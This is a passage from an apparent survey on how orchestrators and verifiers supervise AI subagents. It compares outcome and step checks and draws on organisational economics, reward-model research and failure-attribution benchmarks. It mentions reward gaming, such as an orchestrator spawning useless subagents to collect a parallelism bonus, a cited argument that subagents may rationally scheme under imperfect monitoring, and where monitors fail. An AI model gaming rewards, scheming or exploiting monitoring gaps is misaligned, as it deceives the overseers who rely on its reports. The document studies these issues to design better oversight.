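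The old runs therefore have to cover what the new policy does, and the theorem's condition specifies how closely. For each action in each state, the relevant ratio is how often the new policy takes that action there divided by how often the old policy did. C is the largest of these ratios, and it must not be too big. Earlier analyses of outcome data generally used the same ratio for complete trajectories, which can be vastly larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state doesn't depend on earlier choices. The old policy tosses a coin at every step, and the new one always takes the first option. C is then 2, but the ratio for the complete trajectory is 2²⁰, about a million.

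Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough. If n is the number of recorded runs and N the number of candidate functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

√(H³ × C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here, "polynomial in the length of the task" means that a task twice as long needs eight times as many runs for the same guarantee, if everything else is equal. With the ratio for complete trajectories, each extra step in the coin-tossing example would double the number of runs needed.

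The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Take a state that many old runs pass through, such as having a file with the right columns. Suppose the chosen function scores some of these runs 0.3 too high up to that point and others correctly. Both groups continue in the same ways, so no later error can cancel the earlier one in both, and some totals will be wrong. A function that fits the data well must therefore have nearly the same error so far on every route to a common state, and the error still to come must nearly cancel it. The errors also nearly cancel when a new policy passes through that state, even if it joins the first half of one old run to the second half of another. States where this fails must be rare in the old runs, and the new policy reaches them at most C times as often.

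Jia and colleagues also examine scoring each step by running the agent onwards from it, as in Math-Shepherd. They prove that using Q(s, a) as the score can lead to the wrong policy, while using the advantage, Q minus the value of the situation before the action, recovers the best policy.

For example, suppose A first chooses between using a ready-made table, which is right 80 percent of the time, and querying a database. The query always works if A writes it properly. Currently, A chooses each option half the time, and when it chooses the query, it writes it properly half the time.

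| Route | Q at each step | Sum of Q | Advantage at each step | Sum of advantages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ready-made table | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.15, 0 | 0.15 |
| Database, query written properly | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.15, +0.5 | 0.35 |

Adding up Q ranks the table above the database, although the database route would succeed every time if A learned to write the query. Adding up advantages reverses that ranking.

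Jia and colleagues conclude that if step supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is limited algorithms rather than missing information in the outcomes. For language-model agents, however, the coverage condition is a serious obstacle. They note that in the usual token-by-token treatment of a language model, the state contains the whole text so far. Two different trajectories therefore never reach the same state, and covering single steps is as hard as covering complete trajectories. A subagent whose context holds its full history has the same problem, unless a shorter description of its situation, such as the files it has produced, is enough to predict the rest of its run.

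The theorem also assumes that the recorded total is the true sum of the step rewards, so more data can't make up for a weak test. It concerns how much data is needed, not how much computation, so finding the best-fitting function or the best policy might still be impractical. It doesn't address exploration, because it assumes runs that already cover good behaviour. It also doesn't address harm done during a run, which a low total at the end can't undo.

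### An orchestrator trained on results

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator trained mainly on whether the whole task succeeded. The orchestrator learns when to create subagents and what to give them. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training treats their outputs like responses from any other tool.

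An outcome reward can't show which subagents worked well. This credit assignment problem is part of the reason Moonshot froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator. Training then improves only one agent's decisions, but the reward still doesn't show which of those decisions mattered.

The task outcome wasn't enough by itself, so the full reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × finish rate + task outcome

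The orchestrator receives the parallelism reward for creating subagents. Moonshot added it because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything alone and never learn what delegation could achieve. But the orchestrator can exploit this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. To prevent that, Moonshot also rewarded completed subtasks through the finish rate. During training, it gradually reduced the weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that in the end only the task outcome counted.

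Both sides can use this example. With an outcome reward alone, the orchestrator risked getting stuck, which is the exploration problem that the theorem does not address. But the orchestrator could game the first reward for intermediate behaviour, so Moonshot needed a second reward to guard against that, and it did not want either reward to shape the finished model.

Moonshot also limited the length of runs by counting "critical steps". For each stage of a run, the count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 6, 10 and 4 steps, the stage counts as 11, not 21. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 5 steps reduces the count to 7, but adding idle subagents doesn't reduce it. The count uses only the number of steps each subagent took, without examining what it did.

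On broad searches, the trained swarm scored 79.0 percent, against 72.8 percent for a single agent, on a measure that combines finding the right items with leaving out wrong ones. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. Because the comparison was with a single agent, it doesn't show how an orchestrator trained on step scores would have done. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, but adds that outsiders can't reproduce it from what Moonshot has disclosed.

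Training on results also requires deciding whose results to reward. In *s³* (2026), groups of agents that could message each other learned two kinds of task, finding an exit and combining information that each agent held privately. Rewarding each agent only for its own success still taught the agents to explore well on the exit task, because any of them could reach the exit alone and teammates' reports helped. On the information task, individual rewards failed and the agents learned to stay silent. Outcome training also depended heavily on its starting point. On the exit task, training from the base model raised the group's success only modestly, while groups that had first learned from demonstrations started much higher and kept improving.

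Later developers have only partly kept to DeepSeek's approach. Much of their work still centers on the final result, but they have gone back to using learned judges and to scoring parts of the path. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot's earlier model learned both from checkable rewards and from scoring its own outputs against written criteria. *AgentJet* (2026) reports on an agent that writes financial research reports. Its reward combined four scores for the work with a penalty for tool calls, and rose from about 0.50 to 0.75 during training. The agent learned to score higher, but its reports may or may not have improved. In October 2026, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) proposed verifiable process rewards for agents, which would avoid DeepSeek's objection to learned judges.

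### What delegation is for

Reading every step also conflicts with the reason for having subagents. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the main agent of the later K2.6 model can direct up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps, while itself overseeing 15. If it read all 4,000, it would take back much of the work it had delegated. A separate verifier could read them instead, but someone would still have to decide how far to trust the verifier's summary.

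In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose dividing work so that an orchestrator can rely more on checking results. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an orchestrator may delegate a task only if it has a precise way to verify the outcome. If the output is too subjective, complex or resource-intensive to verify, the orchestrator keeps splitting the task until it can check every part with an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

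For the market brief, the procedure might go like this:

1. No program can test "write a good two-page brief", so the orchestrator splits it into a table, growth rates and a text.
2. The table has a test, because its total should match the regulator's published figure. The growth rates have one too, because a short program can recompute them.
3. The text has no test yet, so the orchestrator splits it again. A program can check that every number in the text appears in the table, and a verifier can check that every other claim has a source.
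4. Whether the brief emphasises the right things remains untested, however finely the orchestrator divides the work.

Taken literally, the rule forbids delegating that last part to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to do some parts of a task, and deciding what to emphasize is an obvious candidate.

Splitting work also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiating, writing contracts and verifying all take effort, so jobs below a certain size are better done directly. Parts that each pass their own check can still fail when combined, as in the run by Afoud and Wu's system that ended with James Cook. And the more finely an orchestrator divides the work, the more its outcome checks resemble step checks, as when it tests A's table before B starts.

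Contract-first decomposition is a design proposal, and its weak point is the assumption that small parts are easier to verify than large ones. That assumption holds for the growth rates but may not hold for software, where each function can pass its tests even though the overall design has a flaw that shows up only when thousands of people use the program.

### Results that come late or never

Supporters of outcome checks can argue that these checks work even for tasks that seem to have no result apart from the steps. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, gives the example of proofs, in which every step must be right. In the supporters' view, the proof is itself the result, and checking it line by line is an outcome check because the verifier doesn't need to see the dead ends the agent explored first. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it.

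That reply doesn't apply to a research report, which can be readable and plausible but still wrong. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and that the correct answer can change as sources change. It suggests combining checks on whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the report includes certain key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative rather than just the first ones found. The last check would have caught A if A's file named the newspaper. Otherwise, the verifier would have needed A's tool calls.

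Judging results has less of an advantage when nobody can write fixed rules to check them, so DeepSeek's approach of using such rules isn't available. The judge is then usually a language model applying written criteria, and the agent can learn to produce whatever the model scores highly, much as it could with a judge of steps. Anthropic recommends comparing these judges frequently with human experts.

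When checking the final result would come too late to prevent damage, the orchestrator can sometimes ask for a reversible result instead. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an email, which is irreversible, with drafting one, which is reversible. If a subagent may only write drafts, the orchestrator can check them before anything leaves the system. Similarly, a developer can have a subagent work on a copy of a database. But some actions have no draft version. A subagent that negotiates with a supplier commits itself a little with every message, and by the time the orchestrator has an agreement to inspect, the supplier already knows what the buyer was willing to pay.

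Drafts don't help either with the 30-year policy forecasts that Stuhlmüller and Byun used as their example. An orchestrator could score a forecasting subagent on questions that resolve within a month, but skill at those may not carry over to 30-year forecasts. Until the outcomes are known, the orchestrator can only judge a forecast by its evidence and reasoning.

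## The case for letting the task decide

A subscriber table and a 30-year forecast need different checks. Decades ago, researchers who study human organizations developed contingency theory, which holds more generally that no form of supervision is best everywhere and that managers should choose the one that fits the work.

### Two questions about the work

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management researcher William Ouchi compares two departments of a parts distributor. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers with a staff of only 22. The warehousing department, which stored and shipped the items, needed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers. Ouchi attributes the difference in staffing to what each department had to monitor. A purchasing officer asked three or four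 manufacturers for a price and compared the offers, without studying how any of them made the part. A warehouse foreman had no price to go by, so he watched people pick and pack, compared what they did with written rules, and checked each worker's output record at the end of the day.

Ouchi argues that the right form of control depends on whether the supervisor knows which actions lead to a good result and whether the supervisor can measure that result.

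| | Supervisor knows which actions work | Supervisor doesn't know |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Result is easy to measure** | Check behaviour or results (the Apollo moon programme) | Check results (a fashion boutique) |
| **Result is hard to measure** | Check behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Rely on selection, training and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can plant, engineers understand the process so well that if every worker and machine does the right thing, they know the cans are good without looking at them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. The Apollo programme could have checked either steps or results. Ouchi says organisations normally use the cheaper check in such cases, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers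 monitored every step. The severity of failure therefore matters too, although it isn't one of his two questions.

A research laboratory can't rely on checking either steps or results, because no rules reliably lead to a discovery and people may need fifty years to appreciate one. Companies therefore hire scientists whose long training has taught them what good research is, and they encourage seminars, conferences and publication to reinforce those values. Ouchi calls this "clan" control. He warns that an organization that relies on imprecise measurements instead will probably reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

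The laboratory weakens part of the argument for step checks. Stuhlmüller and Byun recommend supervising the process when results arrive too late, but that requires an evaluator that can recognise a good step. A verifier can spot a misquoted statistic in a 30-year forecast but may be unable to judge which forecasting methods work over 30 years.

### A test in a shopping centre

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested these ideas by looking at how shops pay their assistants. She surveyed the 95 specialty shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54. She counted a salary or hourly wage as rewarding behaviour and commission as rewarding results. If Ouchi is right, shops where selling is routine should pay salaries, because a manager can see whether someone is doing the job, and shops where selling takes skill and long conversations should pay commission.

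Eisenhardt measured how routine the selling was by asking how much help customers received, how much effort they put into choosing, how long a sale took, and how long a new assistant needed to learn the job. She added three factors from economics: how easily managers could watch their staff, how expensive it was to track each person's sales, and how risky the business was. Risk matters because assistants on commission earn less when they have bad luck as well as when they work badly.

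Her model sorted 45 of the 54 shops correctly, or 83 percent. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61 percent. The best predictor of how shops paid people was how routine the job was, and the weakest was business risk. The model had been fitted to the same 54 shops, though, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The study also doesn't show whether shops that followed the pattern did better. Eisenhardt assumes that competition in retail pushes shops towards efficient practices.

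She also points out that managers can make a job easier to check. They can make the work routine enough to observe, or pay for better information about complicated work. An orchestrator does something similar when it keeps splitting a task until every part has a test.

### When a second signal is worth having

A supervisor who already measures results may wonder whether to look at behaviour as well. The economist Bengt Holmström gave a precise answer. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, describes a principal who delegates work to an agent and can't see how hard the agent tries. The principal sees the result, x, and could also use another signal, y, such as a supervisor's notes. Under what became known as the informativeness principle, y is worth using if it says something about the agent's conduct that x does not. It is worthless when

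P(x, y | e) = P(x | e) × P(y | x)

Here e is the agent's effort, and the left side is the probability of seeing both x and y at that level of effort. Effort doesn't appear in the last term, so once the principal knows the result, the signal is equally likely whether the agent worked hard or not.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does. The insurer should then make the owner pay a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest, because the insurer learns nothing more about the owner's precautions from the size of the damage.

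In the market brief, x could be whether subagent A's file passes the orchestrator's test, and y the log of A's tool calls. Suppose a careful run passes 90 percent of the time and a careless run 60 percent. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely from a careful run as from a careless one. Suppose also that, among runs that pass, the log shows a successful download from the regulator in 95 percent of careful runs but only 20 percent of careless ones. A pass with a download is then about 7 times as likely from a careful run (0.9 × 0.95 against 0.6 × 0.2), and a pass without one is about 11 times as likely from a careless run. The log is therefore well worth having, whereas a second copy of the test result would add nothing.

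Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value, but only if collecting and using it costs nothing, so it doesn't follow that an orchestrator should read every trajectory. He notes that a principal can save money by collecting the signal only after a bad result, or only at random. Looking only after bad results would have missed A, whose file seemed fine.

### Duties that nobody can measure

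The 1979 model has only one kind of effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider agents with several duties, some of which the principal can't measure. In their main example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may put more work into the tested skills and less into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

They prove a stronger result about a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The contractor has limited attention, doesn't mind which duties get it, and will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured duties get no attention.

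If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either duty and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Dislike of that risk is the usual reason in economics for keeping bonuses small. Under less extreme assumptions, a bonus can be worthwhile, but it should be smaller than if speed were the only duty.

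In his lecture, Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, a bank that rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The bank could count accounts accurately, but the count was a poor measure of what it wanted.

Holmström and Milgrom also discuss remedies other than pay. One is to put easily measured duties into one job and the others into another, so that strong incentives for the measurable work don't draw attention from the rest. The orchestrator in the market brief has roughly done this by giving the table and the growth rates to A and B, and the text to C. Another is to restrict what the agent may do. If A's tools had been limited to the regulator's website, A could not have copied numbers from a newspaper, and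 the orchestrator would have had one less thing to check.

### Task properties for AI agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues apply contingency theory to AI and argue that the amount of oversight should depend on the task. Four of the eleven task characteristics they list matter most here:

- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects.
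- Criticality is how important the task is and how much harm a failure would do.
- Uncertainty covers unclear inputs, an unpredictable environment and doubtful chances of success.

Verifiability closely matches Ouchi's question about measuring results. Reversibility and criticality explain why the Apollo programme needed so many controllers. But nothing on the list directly matches Ouchi's other question, whether the supervisor knows which actions work. That gap matters because a verifier that can't recognise a good step gains little from seeing every step.

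Tomašev and colleagues likewise distinguish outcome-level from process-level monitoring. They consider the latter essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result, though it takes more resources. Their process-level monitoring is somewhat broader than checking each step, since it can include testing a finished file halfway through a project.

They treat what the orchestrator checks separately from how it gets its information. The orchestrator can ask a subagent for status updates or watch a shared folder for changes. Watching the folder is less intrusive but less precise.

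Sometimes the orchestrator can't see a subagent's steps. If the subagent belongs to another company, that company may refuse to share the log because it could expose private data or trade secrets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data. If the subagent passes part of the job to another agent, it can send back a signed report on that agent's work. The orchestrator then has to judge how well the subagent monitors others.

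The response to a failure should also depend on the subtask. The orchestrator can automatically give a failed subtask to another agent if it is reversible, but the system should stop immediately or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on organization theory and existing technology for this proposal, but they don't test whether orchestrators that follow their advice do better than orchestrators that always use the same check.

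### Four jobs

The table applies the four properties, along with Ouchi's two questions, to jobs that an orchestrator might delegate.

| Job | Can the orchestrator verify the result? | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of failure | Uncertainty | Main check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fixing a bug with good tests | Yes, within minutes | Yes, before release | Usually low | Low | Run the tests |
| Searching the literature | Partly | Yes | Moderate | High | Test the list and read the search log |
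| Sending a payment | Yes, but too late | Often not | High | Low | Inspect the payment before it goes out |
| Writing strategy advice | Hardly at all | Until someone acts on it | High | High | Check the facts, then have a person judge |

**Fixing a bug.** This is like the boutique, since there may be many good ways to do it and the result is easy to test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call software engineering something of an exception among the jobs people give to agents. Programs can check its outputs, and errors show up quickly. The orchestrator can judge the outcome with tests, which it should keep where the subagent can't edit them. It may also want a reviewer to judge the outcome by reading the changed lines, because tests rarely measure whether the next programmer will understand the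 code.

When a subagent searches the literature, the orchestrator can check that every paper on its list exists and is relevant, but can't tell from the list which papers are missing. The search log helps because a list of 30 relevant papers deserves more trust if the subagent searched four databases with several different terms than if it ran one search and stopped. This is an application of the informativeness principle, and it requires only the queries and the number of results, not the chain of thought. The orchestrator can also measure coverage directly by withholding five papers it already knows are important and counting how many the subagent finds. If a developer trained the subagent only on the accuracy of its lists, it could learn to return a few safe papers, much as a contractor with a bonus for speed neglects everything else.

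An orchestrator should check a payment just before the subagent sends it, because it may be unable to get the money back afterwards. A program can compare the recipient and amount with the invoice, and a person can approve large sums. The orchestrator should also check where the invoice came from, since a payment will match its invoice even if the subagent took that invoice from a fraudulent email. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general danger of malicious content tricking an agent into misusing its valid permissions. They suggest granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of the task. For small, routine payments, a spending limit may be enough.

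**Writing strategy advice.** Suppose a subagent advises a broadband company on whether to expand into a neighbouring country. It may take years to see whether the recommendation was right, and even then nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Reid and colleagues note that long-range planning has no correct answer to compare a plan with. A verifier can check the market figures, the calculations and whether the sources support the claims. That would catch careless work but not show whether expansion is wise. The job belongs in the same cell as the research laboratory, so choosing a good adviser matters a great deal. Advice does no harm until someone follows it, so a person can weigh it first.

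The same kind of job doesn't always belong in the same category. A bug fix in software that controls a hospital pump can do serious harm if it's wrong, even if the tests are excellent, and a literature search becomes critical if a doctor will use it to choose a treatment. An orchestrator that picks its checks based only on the name of the job would pick the wrong ones in both cases.

### Where the comparison with workers fails

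Most of the economic theory assumes that workers dislike effort and respond to pay, and neither assumption fits a subagent well. In Holmström's model, the agent gives something up by working harder. A subagent that stops after one search may have reached a token limit, or its training may have favoured short runs, but it isn't stopping to avoid effort. It also receives nothing when the orchestrator accepts its file.

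Holmström showed that even very rare inspections can keep a worker performing properly if they reveal exactly what the worker did and the penalty is severe enough. This result doesn't carry over to a system in use, because a subagent has no wages to lose. An orchestrator that inspects one run in a hundred learns about that run but does little to improve the other 99. Rewards do change behaviour during training, but they do so by altering the model rather than giving a worker a reason to try harder. The warning about unmeasured duties applies most directly to training.

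Models can still act like self-interested workers in games where effort reduces their payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much effort to put in. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. This shows that models respond to incentives in such a game, but not that a subagent finds web searches a burden.

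The older assumptions fit much better when the subagent belongs to another company, because that company pays for the computing and effort therefore costs it money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a provider that secretly chooses which language model and how many tokens to use. The customer sees only the final output and offers the provider a share of the output's value. As that share rises past a threshold, the provider's best choice switches from one model to another, so the customer can influence the hidden effort through what it pays.

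Hidden action is a problem inside a single company too, because most frameworks return only a subagent's last message. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring for a subagent that has conflicting goals, has private information about its actions and knows it is being overseen. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though flawed training objectives can lead to similar behaviour. An orchestrator needs checks in either case, because a subagent with no conflicting aims can still misread a table. This differs from economic theory, where, as Eisenhardt notes, control doesn't require measurement when principal and agent want the same thing.

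The informativeness principle still applies, but for a different reason. In Holmström's model, the principal can work out in advance how hard the agent will try under a given contract, so the signal is used only to set pay. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring doesn't help when the agent doesn't mind risk, because the agent can then take on the whole gain or loss and will choose the right effort without supervision. A subagent can't take on a loss. The orchestrator also has to find out whether A's file is sound, and a log can help it do that.

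Even a very noisy signal has some value when signals set pay, but when the orchestrator only accepts or rejects a file, a signal is useful only if it could change that decision. Suppose the orchestrator accepts any file that is at least 90 percent likely to be sound. If A's file is 97 percent likely to be sound and the worst possible log would lower that to 94, reading the log wastes tokens.

Developers also have an advantage over employers in choosing whom to trust. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes hidden actions, which a principal can uncover by monitoring, from hidden characteristics, which it can investigate before delegating. An employer might interview an applicant three times, but a developer can run the same model on a thousand practice tasks and then use as many copies as the job needs. For work like strategy advice, such testing could partly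 replace the long training that Ouchi's laboratory relies on, but it would require practice tasks with known answers, and strategy has few.

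## How many mistakes each kind of check catches

Most of the experiments on step checks described so far used a single model working alone. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested step checks on teams. To measure what checking adds to an existing team, the researchers took six multi-agent systems, left each team's way of working unchanged, and added a verifier that intervenes while the agents work.

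### A verifier inside six teams

In Debate, two agents answer the question and revise their answers over three rounds after reading each other's. DyLAN has four agents, and the connections between them can change. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS use sample questions to search for a good workflow. In MAS-Zero, one agent designs a new team for each question, so it is the most like an orchestrator with subagents. All the agents ran on GPT-5 mini. The questions were the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and 103 GAIA questions about finding information.

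Each time an agent is due to respond, the system generates three candidate responses, and the verifier passes the best one to the rest of the team. In a variant of the experiment, the system generates three versions of a whole round of work and the verifier keeps one. An agent here usually makes a single model call, so its response contains both its reasoning and its answer. Choosing between responses is therefore a step check on a very short trajectory.

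The table gives some contrasting results, with GPT-5 mini also as the judge. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

| Team and test | No verifier | Judge after each agent | Judge after each round |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Debate, AIME 2024 | 74.1 | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| Debate, GAIA | 31.1 | 30.3 | 32.7 |
| AFlow, GAIA | 11.5 | 21.7 | 18.6 |
| MaAS, AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
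| MAS-Zero, AIME 2025 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| DyLAN, AIME 2024 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| DyLAN, GAIA | 19.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 |

The judge raised the average score in 29 of the 36 combinations of team, test and timing. Timing made no consistent difference, as checking after each agent gave the better score in 9 of 18 comparisons and checking after each round did so in the other 9. Venkataramani and colleagues write that Debate benefits more consistently from checks after each round, but it scored higher on both mathematics tests when the judge checked after each agent.

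The differences are also small in absolute terms. Debate's gain of seven points on AIME 2024 is about two more correct answers out of 30, and DyLAN's loss on GAIA is about four fewer out of 103. Scores in the same setting often varied by several points from run to run. The results support the view that a judge usually helps a little, but they don't show where in a particular team a developer should put one.

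### Which verifier, and how much it should read

Venkataramani and colleagues compared the judge with a process reward model trained on mathematics and an outcome reward model. The outcome model raised the average score in 22 of the 36 combinations, and the process model raised it in 16. Even on the two mathematics tests, the process model helped in only 11 of 24 cases. The judge had the best score of the three verifiers in 24 of the 36 combinations.

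They attribute this to training. None of the verifiers had been trained on the work of agent teams, and a general-purpose model handles unfamiliar material better than a specialized one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that judges trained for mathematics perform close to chance on tool calls. However, the two reward models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the judge may have done better partly because it is a more capable model.

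The judge doesn't need to be especially strong. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the older, weaker GPT-4o mini lowered the average score on each test by only about one to three points. FARE-20B, a model trained to evaluate other models' answers, did best of the three judges in 10 of 18 settings and tied for first in another.

The judge also doesn't need to read everything. In one version, it saw only the candidates for the current step, and in another it also saw the team's full history. On the mathematics tests, the current step alone gave a better score than the full history in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in two. Two further versions used summaries. These are the average numbers of tokens per question:

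| Team | Steps per run | Current step only | Full history | Summary of everything | Summary of history, plus current step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DyLAN | 4.4 | 1,197 | 2,281 | 467 | 1,650 |
| MaAS | 4.8 | 3,001 | 8,826 | 651 | 3,639 |
| AFlow | 5.2 | 366 | 1,755 | 574 | 914 |
| ADAS | 11.1 | 313 | 915 | 560 | 833 |
| MAS-Zero | 21.6 | 331 | 1,410 | 590 | 861 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a second table in the paper contradicts them. In that table, the summary uses about 25 percent more tokens than the current step for every team, whereas in these figures it uses far fewer for DyLAN and MaAS and far more for the other three. The full history uses the most tokens in both tables.

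For MaAS, the summary used about a fourteenth of the tokens of the full history and raised scores slightly on both mathematics tests. But on GAIA, summarising everything gave the lowest score for five of the six teams. Venkataramani and colleagues think summaries lose details that a verifier needs to check tool use and retrieved facts. In the market brief, a summary might include that subagent A "collected subscriber data online" but leave out the two error pages.

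### What a verifier cannot add

A verifier that only chooses between candidates can't supply an answer that none of them contains. In one case, the judge correctly worked out on its own the answer to an AIME problem about the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. It then had to rank three candidates, none of which had combined the conditions correctly, and it chose the least flawed. An orchestrator that can send comments back to a subagent has more options than this judge.

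This limit shows up in the overall results. When a team had failed a mathematics problem in all three unchecked runs, adding a verifier rarely led it to solve the problem in all three checked runs, even with the best settings. Most of the benefit came from problems that a team had solved in some unchecked runs and then solved in all three checked runs. But failing three times doesn't prove that a team can't solve a problem. A team with a 20 percent chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³), so some of the improvements from no successes to one or two may be luck.

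Checking worked better when the team had more rounds. When MAS-Zero had five rounds to improve its design instead of one, it scored 44.5 percent on AIME 2024 without a verifier and 58.3 percent with a judge after each round. On AIME 2025, the same check lowered the score by almost eight points with one round but raised it by more than three with five.

### Steps or answers at the same cost

Venkataramani and colleagues didn't directly compare spending a fixed budget on choosing between steps with spending it on choosing between finished answers. Their unchecked teams ran once, with no extra candidates, while the checked teams generated three candidates at every step. They didn't test a version in which a team ran three times and a verifier chose a run by its final answer alone.

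The researchers do report how often at least one of three unchecked runs was correct, which is the best score a perfect outcome check could get from those runs. With the best settings, AFlow scored higher than this on AIME 2024, and DyLAN did on AIME 2025. This can happen because choosing along the way can lead a team to answers it wouldn't otherwise have reached. These results would be strong evidence for step checks if they held up, but the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the scores on the same few dozen problems.

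AFlow comes closest to a direct comparison. Its "round" is the complete workflow, so a judge choosing at the end of a round compares three finished runs, though it reads the working as well as the answer. Choosing after each agent scored 76.4 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 69.4 percent for choosing at the end. In the same order, the scores were 58.3 and 60.4 percent on AIME 2025, and 21.7 and 18.6 percent on GAIA. Each difference amounts to fewer than three questions.

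The experiment by Fan and colleagues described earlier is the most direct comparison available, although it tested single agents. For one of their judges, step scores alone gave no advantage but were useful when combined with an outcome check.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An orchestrator that rejects a result also has to decide what to redo. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Their best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, but their best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2 percent of the time. Researchers have since used this dataset, called Who&When, to test newer models and methods.

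*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 126 runs in the dataset that came from automatically designed teams. GPT-5.5 blamed the right step in 45.2 percent of them, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 percent in repeated trials. These scores are much higher than those from 2025, but recent models still blame the wrong step about half the time.

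The dataset's other 58 runs come from hand-designed teams, and the faulty step is harder to find in them. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that searches for that step by following the dependencies between steps. It found the exact step in 46.0 percent of the runs by automatically designed teams but only 29.1 percent of the runs by hand-designed teams. In the hand-designed runs, it came within five steps of the faulty one 53.4 percent of the time.

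For many repairs, the orchestrator only needs to know which agent failed. *FALAT*'s method identified the right agent in 68.0 percent of the automatic runs and 73.0 percent of the hand-designed ones. The method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) identified the right agent in 52 to 69 percent of the automatic runs and the right step in 23 to 38 percent, depending on the setup. In the market brief, an orchestrator that knew only that A was at fault could rerun A and then the two subagents that relied on its file. But an orchestrator that identifies the right agent about 70 percent of the time will start nearly a third of its repairs with the wrong agent.

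How the judge reads the log also affects how many faults it finds. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compares several procedures with GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 went through the automatic runs one step at a time, it found the fault in 24.3 percent of them. It found the fault in 41.8 percent with a binary search, which repeatedly narrows the fault down to half of the remaining log, and in 49.2 percent with a method called ErrorProbe. The low step-by-step result is a reason for caution about checking steps live, since a live verifier has to judge each step before it can see what follows.

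A model's internal activity may also reveal mistakes that its answers miss. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of small models as they read failed runs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the faulty step 47.6 percent of the time, while prompting the same model found it at most 14.3 percent of the time. Developers might therefore get a better verifier by probing a model than by prompting it, but most commercial models don't give access to their internal activity.

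Every run in Who&When failed, so these scores measure how well a judge locates a fault that is known to exist, not how often it misses one. An orchestrator has to check runs that may have no fault, and a verifier that always finds something to blame would raise a false alarm on every sound run.

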